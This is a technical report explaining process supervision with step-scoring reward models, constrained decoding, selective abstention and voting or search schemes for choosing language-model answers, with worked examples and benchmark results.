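# Process supervision, constrained decoding and selective abstention at inference time

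## What the three techniques do and which errors each one targets

Process supervision, constrained decoding and selective abstention are three ways to make a large language model's output more reliable without retraining the model. They operate at inference time, when the trained model is producing output. In process supervision, a second model scores the reasoning step by step. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing anything that would break a required format, such as the layout of a database record. In selective abstention, the system declines a question or hands it to someone else when its confidence in the answer is low.

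Each technique intervenes at a different point in the production of an answer, so the mechanics of that production come first.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them. At each position the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and a standard formula turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The decoder, a separate piece of software, picks a token and appends it to the text. Then the model computes again. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-token probabilities:

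p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}, x)

Here x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the output.

The simplest decoding rule is greedy choice, which always takes the most probable next token. It can miss the most probable text because it ignores what comes after that token. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the best continuation after A has probability 0.5 and the best one after B has 0.9. The greedy decoder takes A and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

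The alternative is sampling, in which the decoder draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different text each time. The decoder divides the scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities, and a higher temperature makes the draw more random. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy choice.

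A highly probable text is not necessarily a good one. Welleck and colleagues note that when machine translation researchers searched exhaustively for the most probable output, they often found that it was empty.

On harder questions, models usually do better if they write out their reasoning in steps before giving an answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, print a convenient example. A fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is three times its numerator minus seven, and the task is to find the numerator. A correct solution calls the numerator x and runs:

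- x / (3x − 7) = 2/5
- 5x = 2(3x − 7)
- 5x = 6x − 14
- x = 14

The model writes these lines token by token, and each line becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose it fails to multiply the seven by two and writes the third line as 5x = 6x − 7. Even if the rest of the algebra is correct, it will reach the wrong answer, 7. Such errors are more likely in longer solutions. If each step were independently right 98% of the time, a twenty-step solution would be free of error only 67% of the time.

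### Three kinds of error

The fraction problem can go wrong in three ways that matter here. One is an error of form. If another program needs the result in the form {"numerator": 14} and the model writes "The numerator is 14" instead, the program can't read the answer even though it is correct.

The slip in the third line is an error of reasoning, which checking the final answer does not always reveal. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to check the working behind correct answers to grade-school maths problems. In the best earlier system for which they had a figure, 14.0% of the solutions that reached the right answer contained at least one wrong step, compared with 3.4% in their own best system. Such solutions are failures for a tutoring program, which needs to show students correct working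 as well as the right answer.

The remaining kind of error is a wrong answer given with confidence. A reader who sees "the numerator is 7", with no sign of doubt, has no reason to check it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that people find easy and used another language model to label the failures. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second labelling model gave lower figures in the same order. Most wrong answers therefore showed no doubt. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct responses, so we can't tell from these figures whether a hedge is a useful warning.

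An answer can involve more than one kind of error. The 7 in the example comes from a bad step, and it also becomes a confident error once the system releases it.

### Where each technique acts

Constrained decoding targets errors in the form of the output. Before the decoder picks each token, a parser (a program that checks text against a grammar) rules out any that could not continue a valid output. If the format requires a digit next, the decoder can choose only among digits.

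Constrained decoding does not check whether the content is correct. For example, {"numerator": 7} and {"numerator": 14} fit the format equally well. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports the same problem on tasks where a model had to plan a workflow of tools. Many of the wrong plans had a valid structure but chose the wrong tool or mishandled a dependency between steps.

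Process supervision targets errors in individual reasoning steps. A scorer rates each step, and its scores can be used between steps, while the model can still take another route, or after several solutions are complete, to help choose one. Ideally, the scorer gives the incorrect step 5x = 6x − 7 a low score, however tidy the following lines are.

The term "process supervision" first described a way of training models and was only later applied to inference. Ought (2022), a research organisation, argued for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes, partly because a system can learn to game an outcome measure. Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, mainly as ways to train a model. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the method as rewarding each correct step of reasoning during training.

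The experiments of Lightman and colleagues show how the term "process supervision" came to cover inference as well as training. The researchers used human labels on individual steps to train only the scorer, and did not train the generator, the model that wrote the solutions, on the scores. At test time the generator produced many solutions to a problem and the scorer picked the one it ranked highest, a procedure called best-of-N. In this report, process supervision means using a step scorer at inference time.

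Selective abstention targets confident errors and acts last, after the system has produced an answer but before anyone receives it. The system releases the answer only if its confidence score meets a threshold. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, the share of wrong final answers fell from 12.7% to 2.7% when the system could decline 30% of the questions. By these figures, out of every hundred questions the system withheld about eleven wrong answers, without correcting them, and about nineteen right ones.

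### Many samples, one answer

The simplest way to choose among solutions is majority voting, which needs no scorer. The system samples several solutions, ignores the working and returns the most common final answer. Uesato and colleagues credit this method, under the name self-consistency, to Wang and colleagues (2022).

The winning answer does not need a majority. Suppose ten samples of the fraction problem give 14 three times, 7 twice, and five other numbers once each. The vote returns 14, although seven samples were wrong, because the wrong samples were split among six different answers. If five of those seven had made the same mistake and answered 7, the vote would have returned 7.

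Voting can choose the right answer even when most samples are wrong, if the errors are scattered across different answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 samples from a small Llama model on each of 500 competition maths problems. Voting chose the right answer on 45% of the problems, although more than half the samples were right on only 20% of them.

The case for sampling many times rests on a short calculation. If a single sample is right with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all N of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

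1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3 and N = 10, the chance that every sample is wrong is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so the chance of at least one right answer is 97%. With five samples, that chance is 83%.

The formula holds for one problem with its own p. It is easy to misapply to a whole benchmark, where p is an average over easy and hard problems. If a model solves half of the problems on a test 60% of the time and never solves the other half, the average is again 0.3. But ten samples will produce a right answer on only about 50% of the problems, and more samples will not raise that share above 50%. Bay and Yearick prove that the formula gives an upper bound when p is a benchmark average.

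Real results can fall far below that bound. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled repeatedly from a coding model on a set of software issues. One sample solved 15.9% of the issues, and with 250 samples at least one attempt solved 56%. Putting 0.159 and 250 into the formula gives practically 100%. (Brown and colleagues call the share of problems with at least one right sample "coverage". In work on abstention the same word means the share of questions a system answers, and that is how it is used from here on.)

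The increase from 15.9% to 56% is still large, and in programming a developer can often benefit from it, because running the tests shows which attempt works. Most questions have no such test, so the system must choose among candidate answers, one of which may be right. For the small Llama model, at least one of the 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems, but voting returned a right answer on only 45%.

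The gap is narrower for stronger models, but it does not close. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition maths questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect selector could therefore have found the right answer in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. In the other 57%, no sample was right, so only a method that produces new answers could have helped.

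Repeating the whole vote is a poor check on its answer, because a wrong answer that wins once tends to win again. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* reports one comparison in which the same wrong plan won in a separate run on 24 of 25 tasks where the vote had failed.

### Right once and right every time

Benchmarks usually report accuracy on a single try, which is now often close to 100% for the best models. But a model in an automated workflow has to be right on every call, even when the wording of the request changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* measures the gap between single-try accuracy and this stricter standard. It has 544 short questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that, for example, change names or reorder clauses. Typical tasks are counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple formatting instruction.

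Kelly and colleagues asked each model each question six times. From those runs they calculated the chance that four tries at each of the four questions in a family, sixteen tries in all, would all be right. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the sixteen-try measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra down to 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Small differences on a single try also grew. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the sixteen-try measure.

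These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and none of the three techniques is designed to fix that. On the families that used text alone, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the sixteen-try measure. Those scores are better, but still far too low for a component that an engineer can leave unattended.

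The choice of remedy depends more on how failures are distributed than on how many there are. If a model that is right 97% of the time failed at random, it would get all sixteen tries right in only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The best models did much better because their failures cluster on particular questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions that it got right in only some runs. Sampling and voting can fix the inconsistent cases if the right answer is the most common one. When a model fails every time, there is no right answer for a vote or a step scorer to select, so the most any of the three techniques can do is make the model decline the question.

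## How a step scorer is trained and what its score means

A step scorer, or process reward model (PRM), is usually a language model further trained to output a score between 0 and 1 after each step of a solution, instead of more text. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a single score to a complete answer. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where such scores guide a model's training.

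### From solutions to a trained scorer

Building a PRM starts with many sampled solutions and a rule for splitting them into steps. Most teams split at line breaks. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on its own line. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits wherever the model left a blank line. But some models break after every short remark, while others pack several deductions into one paragraph. For *ProcessBench*, a benchmark for finding errors, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore had another model redivide the solutions before human experts judged the steps.

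Each step then gets a label, 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The scorer's input is a prefix: the question plus every step up to and including the one it has to judge. A four-step solution therefore yields four training examples. If y_t is the label of step t and r_t is the scorer's estimate of the probability that the label is 1, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = − Σ_t [ y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t) ]

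Scoring a wrong step 0.9 adds about 2.30 to the loss, while scoring it 0.1 adds about 0.11, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. Zhang and colleagues replaced the part of the network that predicts the next token with two small layers that output a single number. Lightman and colleagues kept the token predictor and trained it to predict a label after each step. Both designs can score every step of a finished solution in one pass.

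An ORM can use the same loss with one label for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem, checked the final answers automatically, and trained the ORM to predict at every token whether the final answer was correct. At test time they used only the score at the last token. These labels take almost no effort to collect when a program can check the answer. But a label of "wrong" doesn't show where the solution went wrong, and nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error.

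*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a hand-picked example from a Hungarian school exam. One solution added up an arithmetic sequence incorrectly in its second step. The PRM's score fell from 0.99 to 0.53 at that step and to 0.38 by the end. The ORM gave the same solution 0.84, higher than the 0.73 it gave to a solution with the right answer.

### Where the labels come from

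Human labels are the most expensive. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were correct but made no progress. The PRM learned to predict all three labels, and the researchers counted neutral as positive only when they computed scores. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, since that might have biased them towards one route. To qualify for the main task, they had to match the reference labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

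Lightman and colleagues spent this effort mostly on convincing failures, which are solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Each contains at least one step that the PRM misjudged. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM standing in for the human labellers, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. This selection method also skewed the dataset towards failures, with only 14% of its solutions ending correctly. For most of the data, Lightman and colleagues had labelling stop at the first wrong step, to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple and the human effort for the two kinds of label similar. *ProcessBench* also looks only for the first error, but because it is hard to say whether a valid deduction from a false premise is "correct". Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State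 Propagation*, object that current reasoning models often fix their own mistakes, and that labels that stop at the first error give a scorer no examples of repaired solutions.

*Math-Shepherd* replaced the human judge with repeated trials. Starting from a prefix, a second model called the completer writes N continuations, and a program counts how many reach the known answer. Suppose 6 of 8 do. The soft label for the step is then 6/8 = 0.75, with a standard error of

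√(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.15

The true success rate could easily be 0.6 or 0.9, and halving the error would take 32 continuations per step instead of 8. Wang and colleagues mostly used a cruder hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. With 8 continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. They labelled about 440,000 solutions and describe the computing cost as heavy but well below the cost of human labels.

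If each continuation succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so hard labels can be wrong in both directions. If the completer recovers from a mistaken step 10% of the time, that step has a 57% chance of being labelled correct with eight continuations, compared with 34% with four. On hard problems, where perhaps only 5% of continuations from a correct step succeed, all eight will fail 66% of the time and the step will be labelled wrong. Wang and colleagues checked their hard labels by hand on 160 steps from grade-school problems. The labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, which they attributed to false positives. Their sample was small and the problems were easy, so the 86% figure probably overstates the method's accuracy.

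Another option is to ask a strong model to judge each step directly. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the judge checked every solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time and a single check 76%. The method needed about a million checks for 64,000 solutions, but no answer key. Labels from a judge that could see the correct answer trained a better scorer than single checks without it, but a slightly worse one than the majority vote. Seeing the answer made the judge more likely to pass flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to fail sound steps in solutions that didn't. Voting removes only occasional mistakes, so if the judge misunderstands a step in most of the 16 checks, the label will still be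 wrong.

The easiest labels to get are based only on the final answer. Every step gets a 1 if the solution's answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong. In the fraction problem with the slip in the third line, the two correct lines before it would each get a 0. A wrong step gets a 1 if the solution still reaches the right answer, and this happens often on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with right answers, and the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets.

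Gan and colleagues use outcome labels more carefully, alongside a fifth of PRM800K. For each step their model estimates a "break" probability α_t, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a "repair" probability β_t, that it fixes an earlier error. The probability p_t that the reasoning is sound after step t is then

p_t = p_{t−1} (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_{t−1}) β_t

If p is 0.95 and the next step has a break probability of 0.6 and no chance of repair, p falls to 0.38. If the step after that has a repair probability of 0.7 and no chance of a break, p rises to 0.81. Training compares the outcome label only with the last p, so a wrong answer does not automatically give an early correct step a label of 0.

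### A correct step or a promising position

A human labeller judges whether a step is correct, while labels based on continuations indicate whether a solution from that step will probably succeed. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name PRM for models that estimate correctness and call those that estimate success value models, although many scorers called PRMs were trained on continuations.

A human label and a label estimated from continuations can disagree, as with the slip 5x = 6x − 7 in the fraction problem. A human labeller would mark this step 0 because it is wrong. But a capable completer may carry on to x = 7, substitute that into the original fraction, get 7/14 instead of 2/5, and redo the algebra. If six of eight continuations recover like this, the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. Conversely, "let n be the smallest such integer" is a correct opening step,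 but if only one continuation in twenty solves the problem, its value is 0.05.

Zheng and colleagues point out that completion labels also depend on the model that wrote the continuations, so they may mislead when used to score a different model's steps. For example, labels from a weak model will undervalue a clever step if only a stronger model could complete the solution from there.

Even a reliable value mixes the merit of the prefix with the ease of the problem. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, propose measuring the prefix's gain instead:

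gain = P(success with the prefix) − P(success from scratch)

If a model succeeds 75% of the time from a prefix, the prefix looks promising, but it is slightly harmful if the model succeeds 80% of the time without it. Zhou and colleagues average the gain in success rate from a prefix over several small models, because a hint that helps a weak model may not help a strong one.

Which meaning is better depends on how the score will be used. Tutoring software that marks a student's working needs a score that measures the correctness of each step. A score that measures value or gain is more useful for deciding which of several half-finished solutions to continue.

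### Scores with and without a written critique

The simplest PRMs output only numbers. Others write a critique of the step before giving a yes-or-no verdict. Their score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so if "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these scorers, including ThinkPRM, a verifier fine-tuned on a limited number of step labels to reason at length before judging, and GenPRM, which writes out reasoning or code checks before it scores.

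People can inspect the critique, but the model has to generate it token by token. Scoring eight ten-step solutions with 100 tokens of critique per step takes 8,000 generated tokens, while a scorer that outputs numbers needs one pass over each solution. Sampling several critiques and taking a vote multiplies the number of tokens again.

It is less clear that writing the critique improves the verdict. In the *ProcessBench* experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that general models prompted to critique solutions usually beat the PRMs of the time, and they credit the extra reasoning. But the prompted models were also often larger. Rahman and colleagues ran a closer comparison, training the same 14-billion-parameter model with and without written rationales. It scored 65.7 on ProcessBench with rationales and 67.5 with verdicts alone. On that evidence, a critique is worth the extra computation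 only if the model reasons well enough to find errors that a quick verdict would miss.

### One score for a whole solution

To compare complete solutions, a system has to reduce each list of step scores to one number. Take a four-step solution with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90:

| Rule | Solution score |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.31 |
| Last score | 0.90 |

If the scores mean correctness, the third step is probably wrong and the solution deserves a low score. Multiplying the scores then estimates the probability that every step is right, while taking the minimum scores the solution by its weakest step. If the scores mean value, the same numbers describe a solution that ran into trouble and recovered, and the last score is the sensible one to use. Multiplying values makes little sense because each already estimates the same final result. For example, values that rise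 steadily through 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 on a hard problem have a product of only 0.20.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this pattern in experiments. The last score worked best for scorers trained on completion labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on human or model-written labels. The choice between the product and the minimum seems to matter little. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% of problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. However, the product penalises longer solutions. Twenty steps scored at 0.97 each have a product of 0.54, which is lower than the 0.59 for five steps scored at 0.90 each.

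### How well scorers find the first wrong step

ProcessBench directly tests how well a scorer judges whether steps are correct. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models, and for each one the scorer must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. If the scorer produces numerical scores, the first step below a threshold counts as its answer. The main metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A scorer that approves everything gets 0% on the flawed solutions, so its F1 is 0.

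The task is also hard for people. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and could consult a reference solution, but the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of the five annotators could agree. The benchmark therefore overrepresents errors that experts can agree on.

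*PRMBench* (2025) gives each error a specific type, grouped under simplicity, soundness or sensitivity, so that users can see which kinds of error a scorer misses. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, a language model planted the errors and people checked them. ProcessBench has no such types, but models made its errors on their own, so they are closer to the errors a scorer is used to detect in practice.

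The ProcessBench results vary widely:

| Scorer | How it learned or worked | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Completion labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen test model, 7B | Completion labels | 40.1 |
| Qwen test model, 7B | Model-written labels | 46.5 |
| Qwen test model, 7B | Human labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted critique | 61.9 |
| Gan and colleagues (2026), 4B | Human and outcome labels | 65.8 |
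| ScalePRM, 14B | Voted model-written labels | 67.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted critique, vote of eight | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Filtered completion labels | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Filtered completion labels | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Prompted critique | 87.9 |

The 2026 result from Gan and colleagues is notable mainly for how little human labelling it used. Their model scored 58.3 with step labels alone and 56.2 with outcome labels alone. Combining the two clearly helped, but the combined model still scores below Qwen's 2025 scorers. The top score in the table, 87.9, is from o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, and is best read as a minimum for what a prompted model can do now.

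The three Qwen test models provide the cleanest evidence on labels because Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model each time. Human labels gave the best overall results, with 264,000 examples against 860,000 for each of the others. Completion labels did better on grade-school problems, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels, but much worse on Omni-MATH, with 19.8 against 44.3. This is expected with hard labels, since good steps on hard problems often lead to eight failed continuations and so get marked wrong.

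Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter hard label that required more than one successful continuation, but the results got worse. Results improved when they kept a solution only if the continuations and a model judge agreed on where the first error was. The filter kept about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on that data did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models use the same filter. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, which fits the view that a step's correctness should not depend on how often later steps succeed.

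Completion labels are still useful for training a scorer to choose among answers. When the same test models chose among eight answers, the one trained on completion labels did slightly better than the one trained on human labels. *Math-Shepherd* also reports an advantage over PRM800K in choosing answers to competition problems, although Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to a mismatch between the PRM800K solutions, which GPT-4 wrote, and their own, which other models wrote. Choosing a likely correct answer and finding a mistake are different skills, so a benchmark for one is a poor guide to the other.

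The difference matters most for solutions that reach the right answer through faulty working. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. Math-Shepherd's scorer located the error in about 14% of them, the scorer trained on PRM800K in 33%, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer in 66%. These percentages are pooled from figures that Zhang and colleagues report.

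## Choosing and steering answers with step scores

Step scores can help choose among finished solutions or steer a solution while the generator is still writing it. Choosing is simpler, and researchers have measured it more often.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Best-of-N works as follows:

1. Sample N complete solutions.
2. Score every step, and reduce each solution's scores to one number, such as the minimum or the last score.
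3. Return the answer from the solution with the highest number.

For N solutions of T steps each, with about L tokens per step, the generator produces about N × T × L tokens. Sixteen solutions with ten 50-token steps come to 8,000 tokens, compared with 500 for one. A scorer that outputs only numbers adds one pass over each solution. Scoring a finished solution this way is faster than generating it, although a large scorer can still use more computation than a small generator. The solutions don't depend on each other, so with enough hardware the user waits only for the longest one.

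Score-weighted voting combines the scores used in best-of-N with the agreement among solutions used in majority voting. It adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. This takes the same amount of computation as best-of-N because only the final arithmetic differs.

These rules can pick different answers from the same samples. Suppose four solutions give answer A and each scores 0.3, one solution gives B and scores 0.95, and two give C and score 0.7 each:

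| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 4 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Best-of-N | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 | B |
| Raw-score voting | 1.20 | 0.95 | 1.40 | C |
| Logit voting, zero point 0.5 | −3.39 | 2.94 | 1.69 | B |

Logit voting replaces each score p with its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below it. The four poor solutions therefore count against A. In raw-score voting they add 1.2 points, enough to put A ahead of B.

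### How much each vote should count

*Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight for a vote under some simplifying assumptions. Out of m candidate answers, the generator gives the right one with probability q and each of the m − 1 wrong ones with equal probability. The scorer gives the score p to a right solution with probability f₁(p) and to a wrong one with probability f₀(p). The samples are independent given the true answer, and before sampling, each candidate is equally likely to be correct.

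Suppose A is the true answer. Every sample that gave A is then right and every other sample is wrong, so the log-probability of the observed answers and scores is

Σ over samples for A [ log f₁(pᵢ) + log q ] + Σ over other samples [ log f₀(pᵢ) + log((1 − q)/(m − 1)) ]

Now subtract the total that would result if every sample were wrong. That total is the same whichever answer is true, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of the answers. The terms for the other samples cancel, which leaves a sum over the votes for A, each with the weight

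wᵢ = log [ f₁(pᵢ) / f₀(pᵢ) ] + log [ q(m − 1) / (1 − q) ]

The score term measures how much more often right solutions get this score than wrong ones do. The generator term measures how reliable the generator is on this question. If the scorer is useless, f₁ and f₀ are equal, so the score term is zero and every vote has the same weight. Majority voting is then the best rule, as long as q is above 1/m, which makes the right answer more likely than any particular wrong one.

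The formula also shows why a low score should count against an answer. With q = 0.3 and five candidate answers, the generator term is log(0.3 × 4 / 0.7), or 0.54. If wrong solutions get a score of 0.3 four times as often as right ones, the score term is log(1/4), or −1.39, so the vote's weight is −0.85. Four such votes count against answer A more than one does, because the scorer would have had to underrate four right solutions if A were true, while the low scores would be correct if A were false.

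For a new question, q, f₁ and f₀ are unknown. Kuang and colleagues therefore used a calibration set, a group of labelled examples kept apart from training, to set the weights. Estimating both terms directly worked less well than a simpler rule with one adjustable number, the zero point b:

w(p) = logit(p) − logit(b)

They chose the b that gave the highest accuracy on the calibration set. In the example above, B wins when b is 0.5, C wins when b is 0.2, and A wins when b is 0.05. As b approaches zero, every vote gains the same large constant and the rule becomes majority voting. The zero point b controls how much the system relies on the scorer versus agreement between samples. Its best value differed for each generator.

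Kuang and colleagues tested the rules on 35 pairs of models, made up of five generators and seven scorers. Every rule chose from the same samples of competition maths problems. Averaged over the pairs, logit voting overtook raw-score voting with 37.1% of the computation on the MATH dataset and 21.3% on MATH500, a smaller test set. On MATH, where they drew 32 samples per question, 37.1% is about 12 samples. The accuracy figures are less dramatic. For four of the scorers, the averages over the five generators with 32 samples on MATH were:

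| Scorer | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Raw-score voting | Logit voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B, trained on PRM800K | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama, 8B, trained on DeepSeek solutions | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Llama, 8B, trained on Mistral solutions | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

Logit voting improves on raw-score voting by between 0.2 and 3.2 percentage points. Accuracy rises so slowly with more samples that gaining two or three points by sampling alone would take much more computation. The table also shows that best-of-N is risky with a poor scorer. With the scorer trained on PRM800K, it was 4.4 points less accurate than a vote that ignored the scores, while both kinds of weighted voting were slightly more accurate than that vote.

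Logit voting also did best outside mathematics, but by smaller margins. On eleven subjects with about 100 test questions each, one generator and scorer reached 58.8% with logit voting, 57.7% with raw-score voting and 54.6% with majority voting. When Kuang and colleagues set the zero point on one subject and tested it on the others, logit voting still beat raw-score voting by 0.6 points.

The assumption of independent samples is the weakest part of the derivation. Models often repeat the same mistake, so four solutions that share a mistake provide less evidence than four independent ones. The estimates of q were also poor, with an average error above 0.2 for most scorers. The formula is a good reason to use negative weights, but it can't give their exact values.

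### What step scores gain over a plain vote

The best-known early evidence for choosing by step scores comes from Lightman and colleagues. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Best-of-N got 78.2% of the problems right with their PRM and 72.4% with their ORM, while majority voting got 69.6%. The PRM also led on more than 200 recent exam questions in science and mathematics. The two scorers had different training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Still, the result showed that a good step scorer could beat majority voting by almost nine points with a very large number of samples.

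Newer results suggest that this advantage depends heavily on the generator. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained a PRM using only final-answer labels and compared it with five other PRMs on MATH-500. With 64 samples per problem, theirs did best for all three generators:

| Generator | Majority voting | Best-of-64 with the best PRM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
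| Mistral-7B | 22.8% | 35.4% | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 67.8% | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 71.4% | 0.8 |

A gain of 0.8 points on 500 problems is four problems. The other five PRMs all did worse than the vote when Qwen2.5-7B was the generator. The best PRM led the vote by 2.6 points on that model with eight samples, so its advantage also shrank as the number of samples increased.

This pattern makes sense because a weak generator often produces a right answer that is outnumbered by wrong ones, and a scorer can select it. With a stronger generator, the right answer is more often already the most common one. The remaining problems are harder for the scorer too, or have no right answer among the samples.

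Those three generators date from 2023 or 2024. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models from 2025 that reason at length before answering. Averaged over five sets of contest problems, choosing among eight solutions with a PRM raised accuracy over a single solution by 0.1 points on Qwen3-14B and 1.4 points on gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 0.9 points on a distilled Llama model. Majority voting over eight solutions raised accuracy by between 5 and 14 points. A likely reason for the PRM's weak results is that these models produce solutions with abandoned attempts and corrections, while many PRMs were trained on short solutions that go straight to an answer.

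Step scores have also helped to choose answers to logic problems. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) used a symbolic prover to plant one error in a correct chain of deductions and recompute everything after it, so the position of the first error was known. They trained a scorer on these chains and used it to choose among eight solutions to each problem on seven logic and inference benchmarks. Average accuracy was 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 52.8% and 56.7% when the untrained base model was the scorer. The best existing maths-trained scorers reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the specialised data added only 1.6 and 0.5 percentage points over them.

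### Searching over steps

Best-of-N finishes every solution, including those that went wrong in the second line. Beam search uses the scores earlier. With N candidates and a beam width of M, it runs like this:

1. Sample N candidates for the first step.
2. Score the candidates and keep the best N/M.
3. Sample M possible next steps from each survivor, which brings the number of candidates back to N.
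4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until the solutions are complete, then choose an answer by best-of-N or a weighted vote.

In the fraction problem from the introduction, with N = 4 and M = 2, suppose the two surviving solutions each have two correct lines. The generator writes two versions of the third line for each solution. Three of the four read 5x = 6x − 14 and one contains the slip, 5x = 6x − 7. If the scorer gives the slip a low score, the search discards it before the generator builds on it.

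For the same N, beam search generates as many tokens as best-of-N, because it writes N candidates at each of T steps, or N × T × L tokens in total. But it uses those tokens to continue the most promising solutions. It also calls the scorer on every candidate step, which means 160 calls for 16 candidates and ten steps, while best-of-N makes 16 longer calls. Beam search is also slower for the user. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes how scoring begins only when all N candidates for a step are complete, so the short ones have to wait for the longest.

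The benefit can still be large for a small generator. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with beam search was about as accurate on three maths datasets as a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without it.

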